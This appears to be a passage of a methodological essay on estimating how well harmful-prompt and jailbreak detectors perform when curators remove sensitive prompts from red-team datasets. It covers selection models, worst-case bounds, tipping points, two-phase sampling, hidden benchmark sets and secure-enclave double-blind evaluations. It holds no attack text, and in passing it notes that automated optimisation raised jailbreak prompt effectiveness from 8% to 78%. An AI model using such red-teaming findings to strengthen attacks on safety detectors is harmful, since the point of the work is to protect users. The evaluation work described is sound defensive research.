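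The analyst proceeds in three steps:

1. Estimate how the features affect the chance of release, using both released and removed prompts.
2. Calculate *λ* for every released prompt.
3. Fit the scores of the released prompts to *x* and *λ* together, then use *xβ* to predict the average score over the whole collection.

The first step requires the features of the removed prompts. Heckman calls a sample "censored" if an analyst can use it to estimate each observation's chance of selection, and "truncated" if not. Most public red-team datasets are truncated, because their curators removed the dangerous prompts' records along with the text.

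The model also assumes that the unrecorded factors follow a normal or nearly normal distribution, and it usually needs a variable that affects release but does not directly affect the score. Winship and Mare (1992) explain that without such a variable, the correction relies entirely on the curved shape of *λ*, which researchers can seldom justify.

Their review of the evidence is discouraging. In a simpler related model, wrongly assuming normality did little harm when 75% of the sample was complete, but substantial harm in almost all cases when less than half was complete. Other researchers compared estimates of job training's effects with the results of randomised experiments. Heckman's method came closer than ordinary regression, but its estimates were often far from the experimental results and changed with the choice of variables.

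Adapting the model to a yes-or-no verdict adds another difficulty because, as Mai and colleagues note, the assumptions behind *λ* may not hold for classifiers.

### Using differences between reviewers

Heckman's model needs a variable that affects whether a prompt is released but not how the detector responds to it. The reviewer's identity could be that variable if some reviewers are stricter than others. This works only if prompts are assigned to reviewers at random. If biologists review all the biology prompts, the reviewer's identity is related to the prompt's content, which may also affect the detector's response.

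Suppose a lenient and a strict reviewer each get a random half of the running example's prompts:

| Reviewer | Assigned | Released | Flagged among released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 500 | 460 | 400 (87.0%) |
| Strict | 500 | 340 | 320 (94.1%) |

If removal had nothing to do with detection, the two rates should be about the same. The 7-point gap is strong evidence that both reviewers, or at least the strict one, removed prompts that were harder to detect, which researchers can't learn from ordinary released data.

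The table also limits how large the error can be. The detector flagged 400 of the lenient reviewer's 500 prompts, and it might have flagged anywhere from none to all of the 40 that were removed, so the rate for that half is between 80% and 88%. For the strict reviewer's half, it is between 64% and 96%. Both halves are random samples of the same collection, so, ignoring chance differences, the true rate must lie between 80% and 88%. This rules out the published 90%. Chen and colleagues derive the general version of this bound, which takes the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit across all reviewers.

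Their formula for an exact answer gives (400 − 320) / (460 − 340), or 67%, which is outside the possible range. It is wrong because it measures the detection rate on the additional prompts the lenient reviewer released, and these aren't typical of the whole collection. The formula would be right if, for example, unrecorded features affected every reviewer's chance of releasing a prompt by the same amount.

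Chen and colleagues tested both approaches by training classifiers on 10,459 home loan records. They simulated ten loan officers, assigned one at random to each application, and hid the repayment outcome if the officer rejected the application. The officers' decisions depended partly on a factor withheld from the classifiers. Weighting by recorded features worked about as well as no correction. The method based on ranges worked best overall, even when the assumption behind the exact formula held, probably because that formula divides one uncertain estimate by another.

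A separate experiment with artificial data supports this explanation. In one setting, the exact formula's assumption failed and the researchers added a lot of noise to the estimates. The classifier using the formula was then 43.9% accurate, while the one using ranges was 53.3% accurate.

WMDP's reviewers had no shared standard, which creates the kind of variation that reweighting needs, but the second check on biology and chemistry leaves less of it for an analyst to use. A team could preserve this information by recording the reviewers' independent decisions before combining them.

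### Predicting the missing labels

Mai and colleagues took another approach with BiasCorr, a method for training classifiers when labels are missing not at random. One model predicts the missing labels, and another estimates how likely each unlabelled record was to be labelled. BiasCorr then trains the final classifier on all the records. They hid some of the training labels in three public datasets and tested four versions of the method. The table shows accuracy on test data.

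| Dataset | Training labels hidden | Trained with all labels | Trained only on labelled records | BiasCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 75% | 86.6% | 62.4% | 69.8–85.8% |
| German (credit) | 23% | 72.7% | 69.3% | 71.0–71.6% |
| Drug (drug use) | 65% | 69.1% | 66.8% | 67.4–69.2% |

BiasCorr beat training on the labelled records alone in every case, but much of its largest gain may come from the neural network that predicted the missing labels. The comparison classifiers all used logistic regression, a simpler model. When BiasCorr also used logistic regression to predict the labels, it reached only about 70% on the census data, compared with about 86% with the neural network.

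The way the researchers hid the labels is a bigger concern. In the census data, they hid the label of everyone with 12 or fewer years of education, and years of education is a recorded feature. They used similar rules for the other two datasets. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about removal for unrecorded reasons, which is the hard case for red-team data.

BiasCorr also needs the features of the unlabelled records. An evaluator who had those features for removed prompts could train a model to predict the detector's verdicts, but would have to train it on released prompts. With only the two classes as features, the model would predict rates of 95% and 75%, which again gives 88.0%.

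### What curators need to publish

Reweighting requires at least a table showing how many examples were collected, removed and released in each category. Curators have to assign the categories before removing anything and use the same definitions throughout. The total number removed isn't enough, because it doesn't show how each category's share of the dataset changed.

Those who release a dataset should also break down the removals by reason. If a storage fault had destroyed 100 of the 150 missing disguised prompts, the rate on the released disguised prompts would be a fair estimate for those 100, and only the rate on the other 50 would be uncertain. Some removed examples, such as empty records, may not belong in the target population, and an analyst who can't separate them will give their category too much weight.

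Other records would allow better corrections:

| Additional record | What an analyst could do with it |
|---|---|
| Each released example's chance of release, if there was a lottery | Calculate exact weights |
| A reference detector's verdicts, counted for released and removed examples | Weight by difficulty |
| An anonymous code for each reviewer, with the assignment method and the number each removed | Check whether removal is related to detection |
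| Features of each removed example, without its text | Fit a selection model or predict the missing verdicts |

Individual features could reveal something about a dangerous prompt, so curators might share them only with approved researchers. Merging very small categories is probably enough protection for the counts.

Few existing datasets meet even the minimum requirement for reweighting. An analyst could give each of WMDP's 1,520 public biosecurity questions a weight of about 1.08 to account for the removed ones, but couldn't reweight the whole benchmark without knowing how many questions were removed from the other two fields.

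BELLS-O has usable counts for the translations that failed its quality check. Reweighting to restore the 73 missing harmful translations changes GPT-5.2's 84.4% detection rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. This correction assumes GPT-5.2 would have flagged the missing translations as often as the ones that passed.

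## What can be concluded when the removed examples cannot be seen?

A reader who knows how many examples were removed, but can't see them, can still calculate the lowest and highest possible detection rates for the full set. In the running example, the detector flagged 720 of the 800 released prompts, and 200 prompts are missing. If it would miss all 200, its true rate is 720 out of 1,000, or 72%. If it would flag all 200, its true rate is 92%. This range requires no assumptions about the missing prompts, and the published 90% is near the top of it.

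### Worst-case bounds

Statisticians call the two ends worst-case bounds. "Worst case" here refers to the missing data, not to the detector's weakest category. The economist Charles Manski began the formal study of such bounds in 1989. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, derives them from the law of total probability, which for a detector is the earlier formula that mixes the rates on released and removed prompts. The released data and the number removed supply everything in it except the rate on removed prompts, which must lie between 0 and 1. With *S* equal to 1 for released prompts and 0 for removed ones, putting in those two extremes gives

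*P*(*S* = 1) × (rate on released) ≤ true rate ≤ *P*(*S* = 1) × (rate on released) + *P*(*S* = 0).

If 20% of the examples are removed and the detector scores 0.9 on the rest, its score on the full dataset lies between 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and 0.72 + 0.2 = 0.92. The width of this range equals the removed share, whatever the detector's score. When the published score is high, most of the range lies below it, as do 18 of the 20 percentage points here.

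The same method works for a weighted rate, using the removed share of the total weight, and for a single category, using the removed share of that category. The table uses the running example's earlier split into ordinary and weapons prompts.

| Figure | Removed share | Lowest possible | Published | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts, counted equally | 20% | 72% | 90% | 92% |
| All prompts, with removed ones weighted 10 for severity | 71% | 26% | 90% | 97% |
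| Ordinary prompts only | 3% | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| Weapons prompts only | 69% | 14% | 45% | 83% |

The bounds are tight for ordinary prompts but nearly useless for weapons prompts, which people worry about most. If even one prompt is missing, the lower bound on a minimum, such as the lowest detection rate for any single prompt, is zero.

Medical researchers do similar calculations when a diagnostic test gives no result. *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) describes a "worst-case scenario" that counts every missing result as an error and a "best-case scenario" that counts every one as correct. The earlier scores for gpt-oss-20b are bounds of this kind, 53.6% if missing verdicts count as misses and 77.0% if they count as flags.

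The Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset contains 537 released conversations and, by the earlier estimate, is missing 110 to 170 others. A detector that flagged 90% of the released conversations could have a true detection rate as low as 75% if 110 are missing, or 68% if 170 are. The highest possible rate is about 92% in both cases.

### What an assumption buys

If an analyst assumes that the removed prompts are no easier to detect than the released ones, the upper bound falls from 92% to the published figure of 90%. If the analyst makes this assumption separately for ordinary and weapons prompts, the upper bound falls further, to the reweighted estimate of 82%.

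The opposite assumption, that the removed prompts are no harder than those kept, gives a range of 90% to 92%. This narrows the range far more, but a buyer should want good evidence for the assumption. Yin and colleagues' results partly support it when curators remove blunt, severe material, but not when curators remove attacks because those attacks work.

If neither direction seems safe to assume, the analyst can instead assume a limit on how much the two groups differ. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues, 2026) works through several such limits for medical studies. In its invented trial, a treatment raises the risk of an outcome by about 17 percentage points, but 21% of the outcomes are missing and the available data give an estimate of 13.5 points.

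| Assumption about the missing patients | Possible effect, in points |
|---|---|
| None | −7 to 35 |
| Their risk is at least as high as that of similar observed patients | 0 to 33 |
| The same, but at most 80% of the missing outcomes are missing for a reason related to risk | 3 to 29 |
| Their risk is between a third and three times that of similar observed patients | 4 to 29 |
| The same, with the 80% limit added | 6 to 26 |

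The 80% limit is useful for red-team data because curators remove prompts for several reasons. Suppose they removed 100 prompts as sensitive and another 100 at random to shorten the test. The detector should flag about 90 of the 100 randomly removed prompts, as with the released ones, so only the results for the 100 sensitive prompts are unknown. The range narrows to 81–91%. An analyst needs to know only how many prompts were removed for each reason, not which ones.

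The limit on risk also works for a detector, but it makes more sense to apply it to misses than to detections. The detector misses 10% of the released prompts. If it misses the removed ones at between a third and three times that rate, it flags between 70% and 97% of them, and its overall detection rate is between 86% and 91%. Three times the 90% detection rate would be 270%, which is impossible, so applying the limit to detections would leave the upper bound for the removed prompts at 100%.

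In the running example's first version, the detector misses half of the removed prompts, five times its miss rate on the released ones. Its true detection rate is 82%, so the range of 86% to 91% is wrong. Worst-case bounds can't go wrong this way. Conclusions become less credible as their assumptions get stronger, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

### Tipping points

A buyer often has a particular requirement in mind, say a detection rate of at least 85%. Instead of assuming a rate for the removed prompts, an analyst can work out what rate would be needed:

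tipping point = [required rate − *P*(*S* = 1) × (rate on released)] / *P*(*S* = 0).

The detector meets the requirement only if it would catch at least (0.85 − 0.72) / 0.2, or 65%, of the removed prompts, which is 130 of the 200. If the removed prompts have a severity weight of 10, it would have to catch 83% of them. In the version with the lottery, it would have to catch only 40 of the 100 sensitive prompts.

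Clinical trials use a version of this called delta adjustment. The analyst first predicts the missing outcomes as if they were missing at random, then makes them worse by a fixed amount, delta, and repeats the analysis with larger and larger deltas. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* defines the tipping point as the delta at which the estimated effect crosses zero or a threshold set in advance. For a detector, delta is the assumed drop in detection rate, in percentage points, from the released prompts to the removed ones.

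| Assumed rate on removed prompts | Delta, in points | Overall rate | Meets 85%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 90% | Yes |
| 70% | 20 | 86% | Yes |
| 50% | 40 | 82% | No |
| 30% | 60 | 78% | No |

Each extra 10 points of delta lowers the overall rate by 2, because a fifth of the prompts are missing.

Readers must then judge whether a delta of 25 points, the tipping point here, is plausible. The *Statistical analysis plan for the COMPARE trial*, a trial of therapies for a language disorder, requires researchers to call the results equivocal if a plausible delta could overturn them. Doctors can compare a delta with the smallest change that matters to patients, but there is no agreed equivalent for detectors. Published gaps in detector performance still give some idea of scale. Llama Guard 2's detection rate fell by about 8 points between Yin and colleagues' two highest severity levels, while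 Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell by 57 points on Young's new attacks. I would therefore accept the 85% claim if curators had removed only blunt requests, but doubt it if they had held back successful new attacks.

The method is only as good as this judgement, and trial researchers often don't explain theirs. *A review of the use of controlled multiple imputation* found nine trials that used delta-based methods, and only two of them gave any justification for their delta. An evaluator can avoid suspicion by stating a plausible range for delta before running the detector. The delta can also reasonably differ between groups, as *A four-step strategy for handling missing outcome data in randomised trials* suggests for patients whose data are missing for different reasons. For example, prompts caught by a privacy filter could have one delta and prompts that biologists removed another.

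### Comparing two detectors

Suppose one detector flags 90% of the released prompts and another flags 85%. The first detector's lead on the full set is

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (first detector's rate on removed − second detector's rate on removed).

The released prompts contribute 4 points to the first detector's overall lead, so the second detector comes out ahead if the first trails it by more than 20 points on the removed prompts. Without assumptions about the removed prompts, the first detector's overall lead could be anywhere from −16 to +24 points. This range is twice as wide as for a single detector, because one detector might catch every removed prompt while the other misses them all.

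*Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes two-way tipping-point analyses, used in the evoke and evoke+ trials to find combinations of departures from the main assumptions that would change the conclusion. The next table applies the same method to the two detectors and shows the first detector's overall lead in percentage points.

| First detector's rate on removed prompts | Second catches 90% | Second catches 70% | Second catches 50% |
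|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +4 | +8 | +12 |
| 70% | 0 | +4 | +8 |
| 50% | −4 | 0 | +4 |

A 20-point deficit is large but plausible. Qwen3Guard easily beat Llama Guard 3 1B on the public prompts, but its accuracy was 17 points below Llama Guard's on Young's new prompts.

If one detector's lead over another on the released prompts is large enough, the removed prompts cannot reverse it. The lead must be larger than the number of prompts removed divided by the number released. In the running example, that is 200/800, or 25 percentage points. If curators had removed only 10 of the 1,000 prompts, a lead of just over 1 point would be enough. A table of detectors could therefore show which differences in rank are certain and which depend on the removed prompts.

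### Adding sampling error

The bounds so far are exact because the 1,000 prompts have been the whole target population. If the prompts are a random sample of a larger population, such as a year's attacks, each bound has a margin of error.

*Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) shows how to account for sampling error in the bounds. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side. When the bounds are far apart, the true rate can be close to only one of them, so the whole 5% can go on that side. The interval then needs to extend only about 1.645 standard errors beyond each bound.

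In the running example, the lower bound is a proportion of 72% among 1,000 prompts and has a standard error of 1.42 points. The upper bound, 92%, has a standard error of 0.86 points. The interval for the true rate is therefore

72 − 1.645 × 1.42 to 92 + 1.645 × 0.86, or about 69.7% to 93.4%.

With 10,000 prompts and the same rates, it would narrow only to 71.3% to 92.4%.

The smaller multiplier is wrong when very few prompts are missing, because the two bounds are then so close that the true rate is near both. Imbens and Manski replace it with a number *C* that solves

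*Φ*(*C* + √*N* × *w*/*σ*) − *Φ*(−*C*) = 0.95,

where *Φ* is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, *N* the number of prompts collected, *w* the estimated width of the bounds and *σ* the larger of the standard deviations behind the two bounds. *C* is 1.96 when nothing is missing and approaches 1.645 as the bounds move apart. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, pointed out that their general result relies on estimating the width unusually precisely when it is close to zero. That holds for missing outcomes, since the estimated share missing varies very little when the true share is tiny.

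### When more is missing, or nobody says how much

For a detection rate, the bounds widen by one percentage point for every 1% of prompts removed. Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Counterfactuals under Selection Bias*, found the same steady widening for a quantity that is harder to estimate, the share of patients who would recover with a drug but not without it. In a study of 700 patients, this share was between 0 and about 1.5% when all the records were available. (One passage says 14.6%, but the patient counts support the lower figure.) The range grew as the researchers removed records, reaching 0 to 96% when none were left. The bounds also widened in their tests on randomly generated models.

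Zaffalon and colleagues' method requires the number of missing records, which curators may not have published. In that case, the researchers suggest using an upper limit on the missing share if there is one, and otherwise assuming that nearly all records are missing, which they admit is very conservative.

It is more informative to calculate a tipping point, the largest share of prompts that could have been removed without putting the claim in doubt. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the released prompts and has to flag 85% of all prompts. Even if it would have missed every removed prompt, it passes as long as the released prompts are at least 85/90, or 94.4%, of the total, which means curators removed no more than about 5.6%. AutoRed's builders didn't report how many prompts their sensitivity filter removed, but users could ask them whether it was more than that share. The builders might be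 willing to answer even if they didn't want to give an exact number.

### Are wide bounds useless?

In 1954 William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed a similarly cautious treatment of people who don't answer surveys, but Cochran later played the idea down because the resulting error figures were too large to be useful. Jiang and Ding also say in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2018) that worst-case bounds are often too wide to be informative.

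Manski replies that researchers who get a wide range should accept a weaker conclusion than they would like. A single figure looks more useful only because it includes an assumption, usually that the data are missing at random, which Manski thinks is rarely credible outside an ideal experiment. People who disagree about the missing data can still agree on the bounds.

I think Manski is right about the principle, but the critics have a point about the cases that matter most. A range of 26% to 97% for the severity-weighted rate is too wide to help anyone choose a detector, though it does show that the published 90% is not a reliable estimate of that rate.

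Some decisions can be made even when the range is wide. The detector in the running example certainly meets a 70% requirement and certainly fails a 95% one. When the range is too wide to decide, Manski recommends minimax regret, which means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss relative to the best choice in hindsight. Of the two detectors above, picking the first could lose at most 16 points of detection and picking the second could lose up to 24, so the first is the better choice by this rule, although nobody knows which detector is really better. The answer could change if the detectors had different prices or false-positive rates.

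### Evidence that justifies a narrower range

Better data can narrow the bounds without stronger assumptions. Manski, in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, notes that it can ease the conflict between strong conclusions and credible ones. The most direct evidence comes from testing the detector on some of the removed prompts. Suppose whoever holds the 200 removed prompts draws 50 at random, runs the detector on them, and reports that it flagged 25. The estimated rate on the removed prompts is 50%, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Because those prompts are a fifth of the total, the estimated overall rate is 82%, with a margin of 2.4 points. The test reduces the 20-point range to about 5 points, and the detector appears to fall just short of 85%.

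The holder has to draw the 50 prompts at random. If the holder picked them by hand, the other 150 could be completely different, and the bounds would narrow only to 74.5% and 89.5%.

The test also has to run a detector on prompts from the same collection, which neither Li and colleagues' WMDP comparison nor Young's test did.

Other data can help even if they look weak. Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating Counterfactual Bounds while Fusing Observational, Biased and Randomised Data Sources*, cite an invented drug study in which a randomised trial put the share of men who would survive only if treated between 28% and 49%. Adding records of men who had chosen for themselves whether to take the drug fixed the share at 49%. Manski adds that when ranges overlap, like those for the lenient and strict reviewers, the narrowest may not affect the combined range. If three doctors'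 patients have the same chance of survival and their separate ranges are 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%, the true figure lies between 50% and 60%, and the narrowest range sets neither limit. Several red-team datasets could be combined in this way, but only if they sampled the same population of attacks, which they seldom do.

### A flow diagram for red-team datasets

These calculations are possible only if curators publish their counts. Medicine has a standard way to report such counts. Item 19 of the 30-item STARD checklist (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies) is a diagram of how participants moved through a study of a medical test. According to EQUATOR Network's *19. Participant flow diagram*, it should give the number of people assessed for eligibility, the number who missed either the test under study or the reference test, and the reasons. It ends with the numbers of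 true and false positives and negatives.

A red-team version could look like this, with invented numbers that match the running example:

| Stage | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | What to publish with the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected and labelled | 1,200 | 520 | Sources and labelling rules |
| Extra copies dropped | −200 | −20 | Size of each cluster |
| **Target population** | **1,000** | **500** | Counts by category and severity |
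| Removed as sensitive | −150 | −5 | Who decided, and whether anyone still holds the prompts |
| Removed as incomplete | −20 | −15 | What was missing |
| Removed because annotators disagreed | −30 | −30 | How the votes split |
| **Released** | **800** | **450** | Counts by category and severity |
| No verdict from the detector | 0 | 5 | Refusals, errors and cut-off replies |
| Flagged | 720 | 9 | Detector version and threshold |
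| Not flagged | 80 | 436 | The same |

The severity counts correspond to another STARD item. Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with exercise tests for heart disease, which detected the disease in 39% of patients with one diseased vessel, 58% of those with two and 77% of those with three.

A team interested in message traffic would move the target-population row one stage earlier and treat the 200 copies as missing. Some prompts fail more than one check, so the team has to count each prompt once and state the order of the checks.

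A reader can use this table to calculate the 72% to 92% range for the detection rate and a similar range for the false-positive rate. The detector wrongly flagged 9 of the 445 harmless prompts on which it gave a verdict, a false-positive rate of 2%. Another 55 harmless prompts are missing or have no verdict, so the true rate could be anywhere from 1.8% to 12.8%. Annotators disagreed about 30 of those 55 prompts, and a detector could easily flag many of those 30.

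## Can restricted access recover what was removed?

Someone who still holds the removed prompts can run a detector on them without publishing them. The holder might let approved researchers download the prompts, or keep them hidden and test systems that developers submit. The holder and a developer can also run the test on a locked machine where neither can see the other's files. Any of these arrangements can let a detection rate cover the prompts missing from the public collection, provided that the restricted collection contains them.

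### Download after approval

Waibl and colleagues host all four BELLS-O datasets on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, and people need permission to download them. But the team filtered the prompts before restricting access, so even approved researchers get no borderline requests, none of the 74 failed translations and no handwritten requests on harm to minors. The jailbreak set also leaves out attacks optimised against one particular model, because the benchmark tests whether detectors recognise disguises that could work on any model.

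These may be sensible choices, but restricting access to the remaining data does not recover what was removed. If the curators in the running example deleted 200 prompts and restricted the other 800, approved researchers would calculate the same 90% as anyone else.

Restricting access helps when curators do it instead of deleting examples. Waibl and colleagues, for instance, restricted access to BELLS-O's harmful answers. A team could also keep a public file and a complete restricted one, and mark the prompts that appear only in the restricted file. Approved researchers could then calculate the detection rate on the complete set.

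### Hidden test sets

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, measures how often chatbots give harmful answers. MLCommons commissioned prompts from outside suppliers and drew two sets of 12,000 at random from the same pool (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025). Developers use one, the practice set, to find problems. A tenth of it is public, and the rest is available on request. MLCommons keeps the other, the official set, confidential and uses it to grade systems.

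Developers who want a grade can't tune a system to selectively refuse the benchmark's topics, and the system they advertise has to match the one MLCommons tested. Breaking these rules, even by accident, can lead to a permanent ban.

Because the split was random, a system should score about the same on both sets unless its developer has tuned it to the practice prompts. If a system gives harmful answers to 5% of prompts, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.6 percentage points, so a larger gap would suggest tuning. But outsiders can't publish this comparison, because MLCommons prohibits publicising any results other than the official ones.

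The random split also means that the official prompts are no more dangerous than the practice ones. MLCommons hides the official prompts to prevent tuning, so a good grade is little evidence of how a model handles prompts that are too dangerous to share with developers.

NIST has long tested face-recognition software on images that the vendors never see (Truong, Wang and colleagues, *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*). It often keeps the images secret even after the test. The same arrangement could work for dangerous prompts.

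AILuminate's prompts are hidden but still fixed, and they represent naive users and users with a basic knowledge of safeguards. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who adapted to a specific model would get substantially more harmful answers. In one of the project's side studies, an automated tool raised the effectiveness of prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of optimisation.

### Testing in a secure environment

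Anyone can download the weights of many dedicated detectors, including Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard. Whoever holds the removed prompts can therefore run these detectors on a private computer and publish the results without showing the prompts to any developer.

Proprietary systems are harder to test this way because developers rarely hand over the weights. If the holder uses the developer's online service instead, the developer receives every prompt in readable form. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, propose running the test in a secure enclave, a computing environment whose hardware encrypts everything in memory so that even the cloud company can't read it. The test has four main steps:

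1. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of its software, and both sides check that it matches the software they agreed to use.
2. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the prompts, both encrypted.
3. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. Either can hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
4. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides chose, and shuts down.

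AVERI, a nonprofit that audits AI companies, used this method in 2026 to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The prompts came from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. The announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the prompts.

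That assurance depends partly on Google. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators couldn't inspect all of Google's code because some of it was proprietary. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. AVERI knowingly accepted the uninspected code, but a holder of weapons prompts might reasonably want an independent company to do the verification.

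The enclave's hardware slows the computation by less than 5%, but legal agreements and code review take much more effort. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier trial by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues that used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, and only 71 seconds of that were spent transferring files and computing.

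The 2026 pilot shows that two organisations can run such a test with real secrets, but not how removing dangerous prompts affects a score. MLCommons keeps reserve prompts to refresh its official set, not because they are too dangerous to use there, and Trask and colleagues don't describe AVERI's selection from them as random. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) adds that AVERI reported its findings to Google confidentially and that the public never saw a score.

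Government institutes are well placed to hold the most dangerous prompts because some already work with unreleased models. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, the UK's AI Security Institute was the only non-American body Anthropic allowed to assess Claude Mythos when it considered the model too dangerous to release. NIST is also working with OpenMined, the developer of the software used in the enclave tests, on evaluations that involve sensitive data.

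### Two-phase sampling

The holder can test a random sample of the removed prompts instead of all of them. In 1946 the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published this method, now called two-phase sampling, for postal surveys. Questionnaires are cheap to send, but many people don't return them, and interviewing all of those people would cost too much. Hansen and Hurwitz proposed interviewing a random sample of them and using it to represent everyone who hadn't replied.

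In the running example, the released prompts correspond to the returned questionnaires. The earlier random draw of 50 removed prompts was a two-phase sample. The detector flagged 25 of the 50, so the estimated overall detection rate was 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%.

The released part is exact if the 1,000 prompts are the whole target population, so only the draw adds uncertainty. Let *N* be the number of removed prompts, *n* the number drawn, *r* the detection rate on those drawn and *P*(*S* = 0) the removed share of all prompts. Then

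standard error = *P*(*S* = 0) × √[(1 − *n*/*N*) × *r*(1 − *r*)/(*n* − 1)],

which is 0.2 × √(0.75 × 0.25/49), or about 1.2 points. If the 1,000 prompts are themselves a random sample of a larger population, the standard error rises to about 1.7 points.

Two-phase sampling gives an estimate that is right on average, whatever the curators' reasons for removing prompts. Unlike reweighting, it requires no assumptions about how the removed prompts compare with the released ones, because it measures the rate on the removed prompts directly.

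A fairly small sample is enough because the removed prompts are only a fifth of the total. In the next table, we assume that the detector would flag half of them.

| Removed prompts tested | Standard error of the overall rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 points | 6.1 points |
| 25 | 1.9 points | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 0.7 points | 1.4 points |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

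The method works only if every removed prompt has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Suppose the holder considers 40 of the 200 removed prompts too dangerous even for a secure test and draws 50 from the other 160. If the detector flags 25 of those 50, it would flag an estimated 80 of the 160. Adding the 720 released prompts it flagged gives 800 of the full 1,000. The 40 excluded prompts could add anything from 0 to 40, so the estimate is 80% to 84%, before sampling error. This range is still useful, but it doesn't measure how well the detector handles the 40 excluded prompts, which probably matter most.

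Holders can also bias the draw unintentionally, for instance by picking prompts that are short or easy to label. A public procedure would prevent this. The holder could number the prompts and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which would expose any later change. An unpredictable random number, such as the result of a public lottery held after the fingerprint is published, would then determine which prompts to test.

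### Testing more of the severe prompts

A simple draw may include very few of the worst prompts. Suppose 160 of the removed prompts are serious and 40 are catastrophic. The detector would flag 90 of the serious prompts and 10 of the catastrophic ones. A proportional draw of 50 would include 10 catastrophic prompts, so the estimated detection rate for that group would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

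The holder can fix this by sampling at random within each group and taking a larger share of the catastrophic prompts. The best split depends on which figure is being estimated. In the table's severity-weighted rate, each released prompt counts once, each serious one 10 times and each catastrophic one 100 times.

| Serious prompts tested | Catastrophic prompts tested | Standard error, plain rate | Standard error, severity-weighted rate |
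|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 1.2 points | 7.7 points |
| 25 | 25 | 1.5 points | 4.1 points |
| 16 | 34 | 1.9 points | 3.5 points |

The last row uses Neyman allocation, which draws from each group in proportion to its share of the total weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcome, √(*r*(1 − *r*)). The holder doesn't know the detection rates in advance, but a rough guess is good enough. Guessing 50% for both groups gives almost the same split, with 14 serious prompts and 36 catastrophic ones.

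The analyst then has to calculate each group's rate before combining the rates. If 25 prompts from each group were tested, the detector would flag about 41% of the 50, although it would flag 50% of all the removed prompts. Treating those tested prompts as a simple random sample would therefore make the detector look worse than it is.

Few teams have tested a system on prompts they withheld. Li and colleagues did so with WMDP's private biosecurity questions. There were only 122 questions, so the team did not need to sample.

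### Material that is illegal to hold

Secure storage doesn't help if possessing the material is a crime. In the UK, the law on child sexual abuse imagery also prevented developers from checking whether their own image generators could produce it, as CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) explains. In November 2025 the government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would allow "authorised testers" to run such checks. According to DIGIT, the testers would include technology companies and child safety charities, and could test systems before release.

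The bill became law on 29 April 2026. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes what is now called the Technology Testing Defence. The Secretary of State can permit relevant organisations to possess generators of child sexual abuse images for an appropriate purpose, such as preventing crime by finding out what the models can do. The Act also makes it an offence to possess, adapt or supply models optimised to make such images, with a maximum sentence of five years.

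An organisation needs the minister's permission to become an authorised tester. The Act is also coming into force in stages, and only certain provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

The factsheet describes the defence as it applies to image generators, so a team that wants to store abusive text or images to test a detector shouldn't assume that it is covered. It is safer to send the detector to an organisation that can already hold the material legally and ask it to return only counts.

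UK border officers can already check a device for known abuse files without viewing them. Their software scans for copies of files in a Home Office database, which holds millions of files found in police investigations, and alerts the officer to a match without displaying it. The software can't recognise new material that isn't in the database. Similarly, a detector test that used only such a database wouldn't measure how well the detector finds new material.

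If a team has destroyed its illegal examples, no later sample can include them. The team could have avoided this gap by recording detectors' verdicts before destroying the prompts, but only if the law let it keep the prompts long enough.

### Leaks and repeated submissions

A holder can't take back a file once someone has downloaded it. Hidden prompts can also leak when evaluators send them to a developer's online service. Truong and colleagues point out that every request contains the full text of the prompt, which the provider could log and later use in training, even by accident. If the material is dangerous, a leak could do direct harm as well as spoil the test.

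These are good reasons to prefer an enclave, or the holder's own computer, to downloads. Two-phase sampling also limits the damage, since a test with 50 prompts can't expose the other 150. Publishing everything has a drawback too. Aithos Foundation's *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots* argues that as models improve, their remaining failures are often specific to the prompts researchers have published, so it recommends keeping test sets private.

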